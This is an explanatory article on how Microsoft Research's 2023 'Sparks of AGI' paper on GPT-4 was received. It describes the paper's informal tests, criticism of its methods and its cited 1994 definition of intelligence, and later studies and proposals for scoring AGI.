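# Reception and criticism of Microsoft Research's "Sparks of AGI" paper

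## What the paper claimed and how it appeared, March 2023

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Later that month, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran et al., 2023) argued that an early version of GPT-4 was a first step towards a machine with general intelligence. The paper's 14 authors worked at Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and the lead author, Sébastien Bubeck, ran Microsoft's Machine Learning Foundations research group. The Sparks paper was a preprint, meaning that they posted it publicly before any review by independent experts.

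A language model is a program that predicts text. As Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, during training the model receives a passage with its last word missing and gives a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", it should rate "deserved" far above "grapes". Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve these guesses. To write, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, and GPT-4 both work this way. Nobody programs in facts about eggs or unicorns. Most of the Sparks experiments address whether a system built like this can understand anything, or only produces the words that usually follow other words.

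Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. It has no agreed definition or test. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* collects proposals including Marvin Minsky's machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car, and the "coffee test", which a machine passes by walking into a stranger's home and making a pot of coffee.

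### Early access, and what Microsoft had at stake

The authors could test GPT-4 months before the public because Microsoft was building it into a product. OpenAI demonstrated the model to Microsoft in the summer of 2022, and Microsoft decided to use it in its search engine, Bing, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model*. The project was secret. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research and one of the 14 authors, said in a 2025 Microsoft Research podcast that after he was "pulled into the tent", he could choose a few researchers to join him, and he picked Bubeck first.

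Bubeck told the same podcast that he had spent a year trying to prove mathematically that models of this kind could never reason. He brought Lee and Bill Gates a problem that he thought no language model could solve. Gates had already seen GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, and suggested trying the problem on it. GPT-4 solved it on the spot.

Everyone with access to the early version of GPT-4 signed a non-disclosure agreement, so a small group met on Fridays to compare findings, the authors told the radio programme This American Life in *Greetings, People Of Earth*. AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* reported that they had the model for six months. A New York Times article of May 2023, reprinted in Khaleej Times, reported that OpenAI had not yet tuned this version to avoid hate speech and misinformation, and that Microsoft considered the public version less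 powerful.

Microsoft had a large financial interest in the result. It had invested in OpenAI in 2019 and 2021, and in January 2023 Microsoft (2023) announced a further "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment", under which it could sell products based on the technology. By May the New York Times put the total at $13 billion, though some of that may not have been paid by then, since a later regulatory filing described in GeekWire's *Microsoft's financial disclosures show how OpenAI is fueling growth* refers to funding "commitments" of that size. On the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running an early version for five weeks, as reported in GeekWire's *Microsoft confirms Bing's AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI's new GPT-4*. The authors were assessing a technology that their employer had paid for and was already offering to customers.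 In Microsoft Research's *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, Lee describes his initial concern that the company was about to make "a big bet" on claims he did not believe.

### The claim

"Sparks of AGI" argued that GPT-4 showed more general intelligence than earlier models, and that its performance on new and difficult tasks, in fields from mathematics and coding to medicine and law, was "strikingly close" to that of people. Its abstract, quoted by AIwire, concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. The paper used a 1994 definition of intelligence as a general capacity to reason, plan, solve problems and learn. Bubeck and Lee later said the word "sparks" was meant to catch other researchers' imagination.

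In a passage that The Decoder reproduces, "Sparks of AGI" also said that GPT-4's progress towards AGI did not mean it was perfect, came close to doing everything a human can do, or had motives and goals of its own. The paper called GPT-4's patterns of intelligence "decidedly not human-like".

A claim with this many qualifiers is hard to refute, because almost any gap in GPT-4's abilities is covered by the word "incomplete". The claim is firm only in comparing GPT-4 with older models and in judging that its new abilities are progress towards AGI.

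Some of the authors made stronger claims in interviews than in the paper. Talking to a colleague in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck listed what GPT-4 could do (discuss any topic, reason about it, use tools, interact with people) and concluded, "This is general intelligence." He accepted the interviewer's label of "lowercase" AGI, and said he would use the capitals if it had memory and the ability to learn. Ronen Eldan, a mathematician among the authors, told This American Life that GPT-4 was as intelligent as an above-average person in many things, then partly retracted this, saying that it could accomplish what an intelligent person can. The co-authors disagreed about whether GPT-4 truly understood, and Lee was still not willing to say that it did.

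### Why the authors made up their own tests

AI researchers normally measure a system with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In *AI Frontiers*, Bubeck gave several reasons for thinking that benchmarks were no longer adequate. One was contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close variants, so that recall can be mistaken for reasoning. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data. Google had hidden an identifying code in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, to guard against contamination, and Bubeck's team found that GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck inferred that the training data had included the whole collection.

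Other benchmarks were too easy. Open-ended work often has no single right answer to score against. If a model's film review differs from the human one in the data set, it could be worse or better. Exams for people are also flawed because they don't test for things every candidate is assumed to have, such as a memory of yesterday.

Eldan had a similar worry. His wife, a psychologist, once passed for a mathematician in front of a professor by using the term "Johnson graph", which she had picked up from him, at the right moment. He suspected that language models also gave an impression of understanding by using the right phrases. Better models might keep this up for longer, but an unfamiliar question should expose them. The authors therefore looked for tasks that they thought GPT-4 could not have seen before.

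Writing new questions is a sensible way to deal with contamination, but these have no answer key and no record of how people do on them, so the authors had to judge most of the replies themselves.

### Four of the tests

The authors asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT, an older system, how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable manner. ChatGPT's answer was to stand the bottle on a flat surface, balance the nail on the bottle and put the eggs on the nail. GPT-4's answer was to put the book at the bottom and arrange the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, spaced apart to spread the weight. The laptop went on the eggs, the bottle on the laptop, and the nail on the bottle cap, point up. The answer also included a warning not to crack the eggs.

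Bubeck based his conclusion on the answer being correct ("this is absolutely the right answer", he told This American Life) and not being online. The contrast with ChatGPT's answer is striking. But a plan can be new even when it draws on facts that are common in print (books are flat, eggs break, wide things go under narrow ones). The answer is good evidence that GPT-4 could combine such facts to fit an unfamiliar request, and weaker evidence that it had anything like a picture of the objects.

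**Primes in rhyme.** The authors asked for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, with every line rhyming. The standard proof is Euclid's. Suppose that the primes ran out, so that a finite list p₁, p₂, …, pₙ contained them all. Multiply them together and add one:

N = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ + 1

Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so N must have one that is missing from the list. This contradicts the assumption that the list was complete.

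GPT-4 went through these steps in order in 16 lines of couplets, which Mishra (2023) reprints in full in *An Euclidean coincidence*. The mathematics is correct. Asked for the same proof as an argument between two characters in a Shakespeare play, GPT-4 produced a second version, in which the new number "must be a prime". That follows only under the false assumption that there are no further primes. Without that assumption, the new number can be composite. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which is 59 × 509.

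Bubeck told a seminar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the poem made him ask "What is going on?" It is the weakest of the four as a test of reasoning, though, because Euclid's proof is in many textbooks and only the verse had to be new. The education researcher Punya Mishra independently gave ChatGPT the same exercise and posted the results in February 2023, a month before the Sparks paper came out, as *ChatGPT3 writes a Mathematical Proof (in verse)*. One of ChatGPT's attempts praised the endless supply of primes without proving that it was endless. When Mishra objected, the next attempt at least set out to argue by contradiction. GPT-4 did better, but the older system could already do part of the task.

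Bubeck woke one night wondering whether a model trained on words could draw. He asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical documents by specifying shapes and positions in code. When he ran the code GPT-4 wrote, it produced a crude unicorn with an oval body, rectangular legs, small square hooves, a mane and a yellow triangle on its head. He was fairly sure that nobody had posted a TikZ unicorn online, since there is little reason to draw one that way. He was impressed that the picture had the defining parts of a unicorn, and he took this to mean that the model had the concept.

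Ece Kamar, another author, assumed that GPT-4 was reproducing a drawing it had memorised. To test this, the team deleted the code that drew the horn, turned the animal to face the other way, and asked a fresh session of GPT-4 to add a horn to the altered code. It placed one on the head.

This follow-up is stronger evidence against plain copying than the drawing itself. GPT-4 could not have found the head in newly rearranged code by recalling a memorised unicorn, so it must have worked out from the coordinates which shape was the head. Kamar, who had thought the model knew nothing about two-dimensional geometry, said afterwards that it "really knows where the head is". How far the result supports Bubeck's larger conclusion, that he was looking at "another type of intelligence", depends on what one thinks a concept is.

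GPT-4 took mock technical interviews on LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Bubeck said it passed those modelled on Amazon, Google and Meta, and outscored every human user of the site on the Amazon one. According to AIwire, "Sparks of AGI" noted that, based on these results, a company could in theory hire GPT-4 as a junior software developer. Bubeck called that reading "a little bit misleading" because an interviewer does not check whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, and GPT-4 would not. He had the same objection to testing it with any human exam.

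In another task, the authors asked GPT-4 to write a program that judges a person's risk of diabetes from their age, sex, weight, height and blood test results, and it did. The task combines medical knowledge with programming, and such combinations were central to the authors' case for GPT-4's generality. Testing whether the program predicts diabetes well would require patient records.

Not every test followed the rule about using new questions. Lee tried a well-known puzzle about what people believe others are thinking. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box and leaves too, and then both return. GPT-4 correctly answered that John would look in the basket and Mark in the box. It added that the cat would think it was in the box, and that the box and basket would think nothing. These additions startled Lee more than the correct answer did. Psychologists have used puzzles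 of this form for decades, so GPT-4 could have produced the correct answer alone from recall.

### Weaknesses the authors reported

Bubeck's main complaint was that GPT-4 could not plan. His favourite demonstration in *AI Frontiers* starts with a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 and asks which single digit to replace to change the total in a given way. Replacing the 3 with a 4, for example, gives 595. A person tries digits and discards those that fail before answering. GPT-4, which produces its answer word by word, named a digit more or less at random. It then predicted its next words from text that included the wrong choice, and defended that choice with further mistakes. Bubeck thought this a very serious limitation for mathematics. He suspected that the cause was generating text one word at a time, and that a system able to plan and revisit its errors would have to work somewhat differently.

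GPT-4 could solve olympiad-level problems but made mistakes when adding two numbers. It did better when told to write out each step, and Bubeck attributed many of the remaining errors to skipped steps. It was terrible at tic-tac-toe. It also hallucinated, meaning it stated invented facts with confidence. When asked about the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, it gave gate C2, but the restaurant is in another part of the building. A second copy of GPT-4 could catch invented details in a summary by comparing it with the original text, but there was no such check for claims about the world at large.

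Bubeck did not call GPT-4 full AGI because it had no memory of earlier sessions and users could not teach it anything lasting. Someone who explained a new software tool in one session had to explain it again in the next. He named discovering new knowledge, such as proving a theorem that no human could prove, as a further frontier. GPT-4 could not do that in March 2023. By 2025, Bubeck had moved to OpenAI and was citing a published result in statistical physics that researchers had obtained with a later OpenAI model.

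"These behaviors are not always consistent," Kamar told the New York Times, an awkward caveat for a paper that relied largely on individual answers.

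## Objections to the method, and whether the tests could be repeated

Researchers usually check a surprising result by repeating the study. Outsiders could not repeat the Sparks experiments because OpenAI never released the early version of GPT-4. Only people bound by non-disclosure agreements could have rerun the egg-stacking prompt on the same model.

The New York Times article in Khaleej Times concluded that outside experts could not verify the paper's claims. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI spent six months fine-tuning GPT-4 before its public release, training it further to make it safer and easier to use. The company explained little of what this involved. When its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was asked how OpenAI had made GPT-4 hallucinate less, he replied, "We just teach it not to hallucinate."

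Outsiders could still try the prompts on the public GPT-4, but that tests a different model. If the public version passes, the ability is probably real and survived the tuning. If it fails, an outsider cannot tell whether the tuning damaged the ability or the original success was luck. Microsoft's statement that the public version was less powerful made failures even easier to dismiss.

The public model also kept changing. In *How is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, the Stanford professor James Zou described rapid shifts in ChatGPT's behaviour and a trade-off between safety and following instructions. Researchers who needed a model that stayed the same could use dated versions of GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the March 2023 version on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June 2023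 version, which developers reached under the plain name "gpt-4", for shutdown on 23 October 2026. By November OpenAI no longer listed the June version among upcoming shutdowns, which fits reports that it left the API on the scheduled day. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated access to a retired model, but other researchers can no longer repeat the tests even on these early public versions, the next best option after the model used in the paper.

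In the paper's defence, much of its evidence can be checked without the model. Readers can check a proof line by line, or run the unicorn code and look at the picture. Assuming the transcripts are genuine, GPT-4 produced each of those answers at least once, but it is harder to know how often it would have done so again.

### Chosen examples

"Sparks of AGI" describes its own approach as "subjective and informal" in its introduction and concedes that it may not satisfy the rigorous standards of scientific evaluation. Maarten Sap, a Carnegie Mellon professor who dismissed the paper as publicity, pointed this out in the same New York Times article.

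Informality matters more with a language model than with, say, a calculator. The model usually picks each word partly at random, favouring the likelier ones, so the same prompt can give a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. Suppose that a model solves a certain puzzle 20% of the time, and that each try is independent of the others. The chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.107. The chance of at least one success is therefore

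1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.893

or about 89%. Someone who tries the puzzle ten times and prints the best answer will usually have a success to show, from a model that fails four times in five. With enough tries even a very poor model looks good: at a 5% success rate, 50 tries give at least one success about 92% of the time. These numbers are invented and don't describe what the Microsoft team did. They show why a reader needs to know how many failures there were.

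This objection affects some of the paper's claims more than others. One genuine example is enough to show that GPT-4 can do something, and in early 2023 that was often the surprising part. But the claim that its performance was "strikingly close" to that of people depends on how often it succeeds, which a few successes can't establish. "Sparks of AGI" did report weaknesses, including bad arithmetic and poor planning, but those weaknesses don't show how reliable GPT-4 was at the things it was good at.

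A sound test can use open-ended questions. Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, made a similar point about OpenAI's own GPT-4 documentation in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella*, a 2023 episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. She accepted that qualitative evaluation can be useful and that the standard quantitative tests also have problems. She objected to OpenAI's cherry-picking of examples, which the company acknowledged in the document. "Sparks of AGI" could have kept its egg and unicorn prompts, fixed the list of prompts in advance, run each one 20 times and given the answers to graders who did not know which model had written them.

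### Secret training data

Gary Marcus, a scientist and author who has long criticised claims about language models, published a reply the day after the paper came out. He argued that nobody could seriously test the paper's core claim, that GPT-4 had a form of general intelligence, because OpenAI had kept the training data secret. A test of general ability has to use problems that are new to the model, and only someone with the training data can check whether they are. Marcus compared the situation to Coca-Cola's, saying he did not expect the company to publish its formula but would not give it scientific credit for an advance it refused to describe.

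Writing new questions reduced the risk of contamination but did not remove it, since a web search covers only part of what may be in a model's training data. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that further experiments had confirmed that GPT-4 drew the unicorn by itself. Even OpenAI would have trouble determining whether the tests were contaminated, because searching the training data for exact wording misses paraphrases, and searching for similar meaning requires someone to decide how similar is too similar. The tests that the team altered by hand, such as the unicorn with its horn removed, are the least vulnerable to this objection.

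Marcus also passed on a warning from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that OpenAI had begun to add users' experiments to its training data, so a question that was new in March might be in the training data for the next version. This also undermines later attempts to replicate the tests, since a model that passes a Sparks test in 2024 may have been trained on the Sparks paper.

Bubeck himself wanted better-controlled experiments. He compared studying GPT-4 to trying to understand the phases of water by staring at a waterfall, and said researchers needed small experiments with "pure water". He gave the example of a Microsoft project called LEGO. By his account, one neural network was trained on systems of linear equations, and another on the same equations plus Wikipedia. When the training equations had three variables, the first network could solve systems with three variables but not four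 or five, while the second could solve those too. Bubeck thought the varied data had forced the second network to learn more general principles, and rejected the explanation that the result came just from Wikipedia's article on linear equations.

If he is right, training on varied text can give a network abilities that go beyond the examples it saw. That would make the generous reading of GPT-4 more plausible, but it wouldn't show whether GPT-4 solved any particular Sparks problem by reasoning or by recall.

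### Tests made for people

On 7 April 2023 Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and Hanna's co-host, said on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that the paper was failed science because it had no construct validity. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure in the subject being tested. Bender complained that the authors took various results as signs of intelligence without properly defining the word or explaining why each test would be a good test of it in a language model. Her objection would apply even if every question were new and GPT-4 answered them all correctly every time.

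She used the bar exam, which American law graduates take before they can practise, as a comparison. It may not predict very well who will make a good lawyer, she said, but it is at least designed to test whether people have the knowledge they need for the job. She said nobody had shown that a language model's score "maps to anything valuable or interesting".

Bubeck partly agreed, and had raised a similar objection to the coding interviews and other human exams. He was less careful about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people are thinking. In the Microsoft Research interview, he said he could not really distinguish GPT-4 from an adult in this respect. He said he had asked it for advice after an argument with his wife, and its answer was so thoughtful that he learned something from it.

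Psychologists can learn something about a four-year-old from a puzzle like Lee's hidden-cat puzzle because the child has not read hundreds of similar puzzles with their solutions. To test a model with it, they would have to distinguish tracking each character's beliefs from recognising a familiar type of story. Good marital advice from a model has the same weakness as evidence, because a great deal of such advice is in print.

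Bender said that she had not read all of the 154-page paper, and that large parts of it were GPT-4's output. She may therefore have missed some of the authors' reasons for choosing particular tests. The more substantial reply is that some of the tasks need no psychological interpretation. If GPT-4 writes a program that works, it can write that program, and an employer may not care what the result measures. Her objection applies to inferring a general faculty called intelligence from a collection of useful performances, as the paper's title does.

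### What peer review could have changed

Marcus wrote that the paper's claim "would never survive serious scientific peer review", in part because the description "early (yet still incomplete)" is so open to interpretation. He suggested that a calculator or Siri might qualify.

In peer review, specialists check a paper for errors and overstatement before a journal or conference publishes it. Reviewers of the Sparks paper would probably have asked for failure counts and perhaps a more modest title. They could not have rerun the experiments unless OpenAI gave them the model, and they would have known no more about the training data than Marcus did. Review would therefore have improved the reporting but done little about access or contamination.

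"Sparks of AGI" was released as a preprint, so no independent expert had to be satisfied before its claim reached the public. This matters more than usual when the authors' employer sells the product. However, AI researchers routinely post work before review, and a preprint can still be right. Readers can judge its arguments for themselves. It is unclear whether a reviewed version ever followed.

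### Later experiments on GPT-4

Once the public version of GPT-4 was available, outsiders could run experiments that the Sparks paper lacked, with many trials, known answers and one factor changed at a time. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a system trained to predict likely text should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood ought to make no difference.

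One of the study's 11 tasks was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, CAT becomes PNG. To decode a message, one moves every letter back by the same number, whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a jumble. GPT-4 decoded the cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a high-probability sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was a low-probability one. The study tested five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0) and found robust evidence of the predicted effects.

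This is a problem for the Sparks approach, because a question can be completely new while its answer, such as a sensible plan for stacking household objects, still consists of very likely sentences. If the finding carries over to such tasks, writing new questions would have dealt with memorised answers but not with the advantage the model gets when the answer is likely text.

However, the cipher results don't show that GPT-4 was only reciting. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), GPT-4 with ordinary prompts did poorly on letters at most shift sizes but was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers. It could evidently carry out the shift but had trouble applying it to letters. The paper also tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its steps before answering, and concluded that GPT-4's performance then reflected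 a mixture of probability, memorisation and "noisy reasoning". That fits Kamar's remark about inconsistency, and it suggests something more than recall but short of "general intelligence".

In 2023 researchers also tested GPT-4 on ConceptARC, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. GPT-4 scored below 33% in every category, while people scored at least 91% and programs specialised for similar puzzles reached 60% in most categories. Bender's demand for validation applies to failures like these as well as to successes. Sam Bowman, an AI researcher who was not involved, said the low scores did not necessarily show a lack of abstract reasoning, because the puzzles are visual and GPT-4 is a language model.

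All these figures are for models that are now old, and none is from early GPT-4. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model trained to reason before answering, still did better on likely outputs than on unlikely ones. By April 2026, two ordinary chatbots tested by Invent with Python (2026) could decode a short message with a shift of 13 within seconds. That is an easy case, since 13 is a common shift and the message was plain English.

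### Patterns in an untrained network

*Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, examined what counts as evidence of AGI. Its abstract refers to spurious "sparks" of AGI, but its main target was a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, and it did not retest GPT-4. Gurnee and Tegmark had fed place names to language models and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They then used a linear probe, a formula that takes a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict each place's latitude and longitude. The probe worked, and the claim that language models contain literal maps of the world went viral.

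Altmeyer and colleagues showed that a similar map can be recovered from an untrained network. They took the coordinates of places in ten countries, blurred them by averaging them with random noise, and added many irrelevant random features. They then passed everything through a small neural network whose weights were still at their random starting values. A linear probe on the network's activations put places it had not been fitted to in roughly the right parts of the world map. This was possible because the network scrambled the location information in its input without removing it.

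The comparison is not entirely fair to Gurnee and Tegmark, because the untrained network received blurred coordinates directly, whereas a language model receives a name and has to get the location from what it learned in training. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that the training text very probably contained coordinates or closely correlated information. Their experiment does show that a successful probe is not enough to demonstrate understanding.

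A second experiment is more telling because it uses a trained language model. The team took a model built to classify statements from the US Federal Reserve and fitted probes that predicted inflation from its activations. They then invented sentences about birds, including one about keeping the number of doves on target to avoid "dovelation". The probes predicted higher inflation when the birds were multiplying and lower inflation when they were declining, though the effect was somewhat weaker than for sentences about prices. Bird numbers should have made no difference if the activations had represented economic knowledge, so the activations were at least partly a response to wording.

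"Sparks of AGI" based its case mainly on GPT-4's answers, so these experiments do not bear on it directly, but the advice from Altmeyer and colleagues about hypotheses does. They warn that researchers tend to ask how likely a result would be if their favoured explanation were true, and forget to ask how likely it would be if that explanation were false. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a system with real understanding would stack the eggs sensibly 90% of the time, and one that only recombined familiar text would do so 60% of the time. A sensible answer would then favour understanding by only 1.5 to 1. If the second figure were 1%, the same answer would favour understanding by 90 to 1. Bubeck's confidence makes sense if he thought the second figure was tiny, but the test could not establish that. Altmeyer and colleagues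 put the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim about AGI.

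## The definition of intelligence it cited and removed, 2023 to 2026

"Sparks of AGI" claimed that GPT-4 had general intelligence, and took its definition of intelligence from "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a public statement from 1994. The statement defines intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience.

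GPT-4 fits this list less well than the paper's title suggests. Bubeck himself said the model could not plan and remembered nothing from earlier sessions, which rules out much of what people mean by learning from experience. But the definition doesn't specify how many of the abilities a system needs, or how good it must be at each, so it can't be used to determine whether GPT-4 qualified.

### The 1994 statement

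The Wall Street Journal published the statement on 13 December 1994, a few months after *The Bell Curve* came out. Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued in the book that genes might explain part of the difference in average IQ between racial groups. Linda Gottfredson, an educational psychologist at the University of Delaware, thought the book's critics were promoting outdated ideas about intelligence. She drafted 25 conclusions that she considered mainstream and invited 131 researchers to sign them, without letting them revise the text.

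Fifty-two signed, 48 refused and 31 did not reply in time. Of those who refused, seven thought the statement did not represent the mainstream and 11 did not know whether it did. The signatories included the ecologist Garrett Hardin and the anthropologist Vincent Sarich, although "Sparks of AGI" called them "52 psychologists". Donald Campbell, a former president of the American Psychological Association who had declined to sign, counted only ten measurement experts among the 52. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organisation, at least 20 signatories, including Gottfredson, had received money from the Pioneer Fund, a white supremacist organisation.

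The statement put the average IQ of white Americans at about 100 and that of black Americans at about 85, with Jews and East Asians somewhat above the white average. It denied that the tests were culturally biased, and estimated the heritability of IQ at between 0.4 and 0.8. It said there was no definitive answer for why the group averages differed. Campbell thought the order of its claims nevertheless implied a genetic cause, and complained that it did not account for unequal education.

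Heritability is the share of variation within a group that is associated with genetic differences, so even high heritability cannot explain a gap between groups. If a farmer sows the same mixed seed in a rich field and a poor one, genes may account for nearly all the variation in height within each field, but the difference in average height between the fields is due entirely to the soil. Mainstream scientists now reject the view that racial gaps in average IQ are partly genetic.

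The journal *Intelligence* reprinted the statement in 1997 with a history and a bibliography. The Sparks paper cited this reprint.

### Discovery and removal

Bender looked up the reference and discussed it with Hanna on *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* on 7 April 2023, about two weeks after the paper came out. She had hoped the statement was the psychologists' rebuttal of *The Bell Curve*, but she found the passage on group averages, which she read aloud and called "flat out racism". On 12 April the web developer Bjarnason, in *Linda Gottfredson*, linked to the Southern Poverty Law Center's profile of Gottfredson and identified her as the author of the definition the Sparks paper was built on.

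"Sparks of AGI" later dropped the citation. In December 2025 Hanna said on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that she believed it had stayed in until Bender pointed out the problem on Twitter or Bluesky; she was not sure which. Her account is plausible, but it is one critic's recollection more than two years later. It is unclear when and why the paper dropped the citation, and whether it kept the list of abilities that came from that source. If it cut the list too, readers also lost a standard for checking the title's claim.

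In the same episode, Bender said the Microsoft researchers had taken the definition without reading the statement's second page. Carelessness is the most likely explanation, since nothing in accounts of the paper suggests that they shared the statement's views on race.

A related complaint concerns how companies correct preprints. In October, Werdmuller (2023), in *AGI Researchers Stop Quoting White Supremacists Challenge (Impossible)*, recommended a Medium essay of the same title and highlighted its point that preprint sites allow companies to "whitewash embarrassing mistakes". His note does not name the Sparks paper, though the complaint fits it. A journal that corrects an article normally publishes a notice of what has changed, whereas a company can upload a new version of a preprint without one.

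### Whether the source matters

Someone who rejects all of the 1994 statement's claims about race can still agree that intelligence involves reasoning, planning and learning. None of the Sparks experiments depends on the average score of any human group, and removing the citation would not change any of GPT-4's answers.

However, by presenting the definition as one that 52 psychologists had signed, the paper also relied on their authority, so it matters who they were and how many others had refused. There were plenty of alternatives, some 70 of which Legg and Hutter had gathered in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet noted that two dozen prominent psychologists had given differing answers when asked to define the word in 1986. Chollet distinguished having skills from being able to acquire new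 ones. That distinction would have been more useful for testing GPT-4, which had been trained on an enormous amount of text but could not learn anything lasting from its users.

Bender and Hanna's main objection would apply even if the paper cited a different source. The 1994 statement follows its definition with the claims that intelligence tests measure this capability well and all measure the same thing. If so, people can be ranked by a single number. Bender objected to this ranking and to then placing computers on the same scale. In 2025 Hanna called ranking and quantifying intelligence a "eugenicist project" even when nobody involved has any link to eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. In a paper summarised by Jaiswal (2025), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue more broadly that the whole effort to build AGI belongs to the Anglo-American eugenics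 tradition.

That history is a good reason to distrust intelligence rankings, but it can't show that a particular comparison is wrong. The measurement problem is more damaging to the paper. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model scores 90 on mathematics problems and 20 on simple games, while a person scores 50 and 80. If the two tasks count equally, the person is ahead by 65 to 55. If mathematics counts for three quarters, the model is ahead by 72.5 to 57.5. The scores don't determine which weights are right. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that predictions of exponential growth in intelligence also assume that intelligences can be put in a single order.

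A model that does better than another at every task scores higher under any weights, so this objection mostly doesn't apply to the paper's comparison of GPT-4 with ChatGPT. The weights do matter in its comparison of GPT-4 with people, because GPT-4 was better than most people at olympiad problems but worse at tic-tac-toe.

### Abandoning AGI as a goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue that better definitions will not solve the problem. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which researchers use the same word for different goals. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work, while an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft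 reportedly required systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

Another trap, according to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, is assuming that a definition can be free of values. They argue that intelligence is like health, because calling something intelligent implies a judgement about which abilities are desirable. They also warn that vague concepts let researchers explore a system without a fixed hypothesis and then present the findings as confirming one. The Sparks paper is open to this criticism because it described its approach as subjective and informal but put a conclusion in its title. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves mention the paper only among the company preprints that, in their view, gain scientific standing without the usual checks.

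They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and let more disciplines and communities help choose them. They accept that someone might find a definition that avoids the traps, but think the words "intelligence" and "general" would encourage exaggeration anyway.

Most of the Sparks experiments could have stayed under this advice. "GPT-4 can put a horn on a unicorn in altered code" is a specific claim that doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence. But a list of specific abilities is little help in predicting how a system will handle tasks that aren't on it, which is what people who talk about generality want to know.

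### Scoring AGI out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) tries to make the term precise by defining AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Marcus was one of its 33 authors.

Hendrycks and colleagues based the definition on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities for AI and gave each a maximum of 10 points, so that a score of 100% means AGI. They left out physical skills and did not try to measure economic value.

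| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

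GPT-4's zero for on-the-spot reasoning is the most awkward result for "Sparks of AGI". The category covers deduction, induction, planning, adapting to unstated rules and theory of mind. On theory of mind, Bubeck could not really tell GPT-4 from an adult. GPT-4 could clearly answer some questions of this kind, including the one about the hidden cat, so the zero presumably reflects a high pass mark as well as the model's weakness. Both models scored zero for storing memories, the gap that had kept Bubeck from calling GPT-4 full AGI.

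The individual scores are more informative than the totals, which depend heavily on weighting all ten abilities equally. If only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted, GPT-4 would score 18 out of 30 (60%) and GPT-5 would score 29 (97%). A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, although a person who couldn't store new memories would have trouble keeping most jobs.

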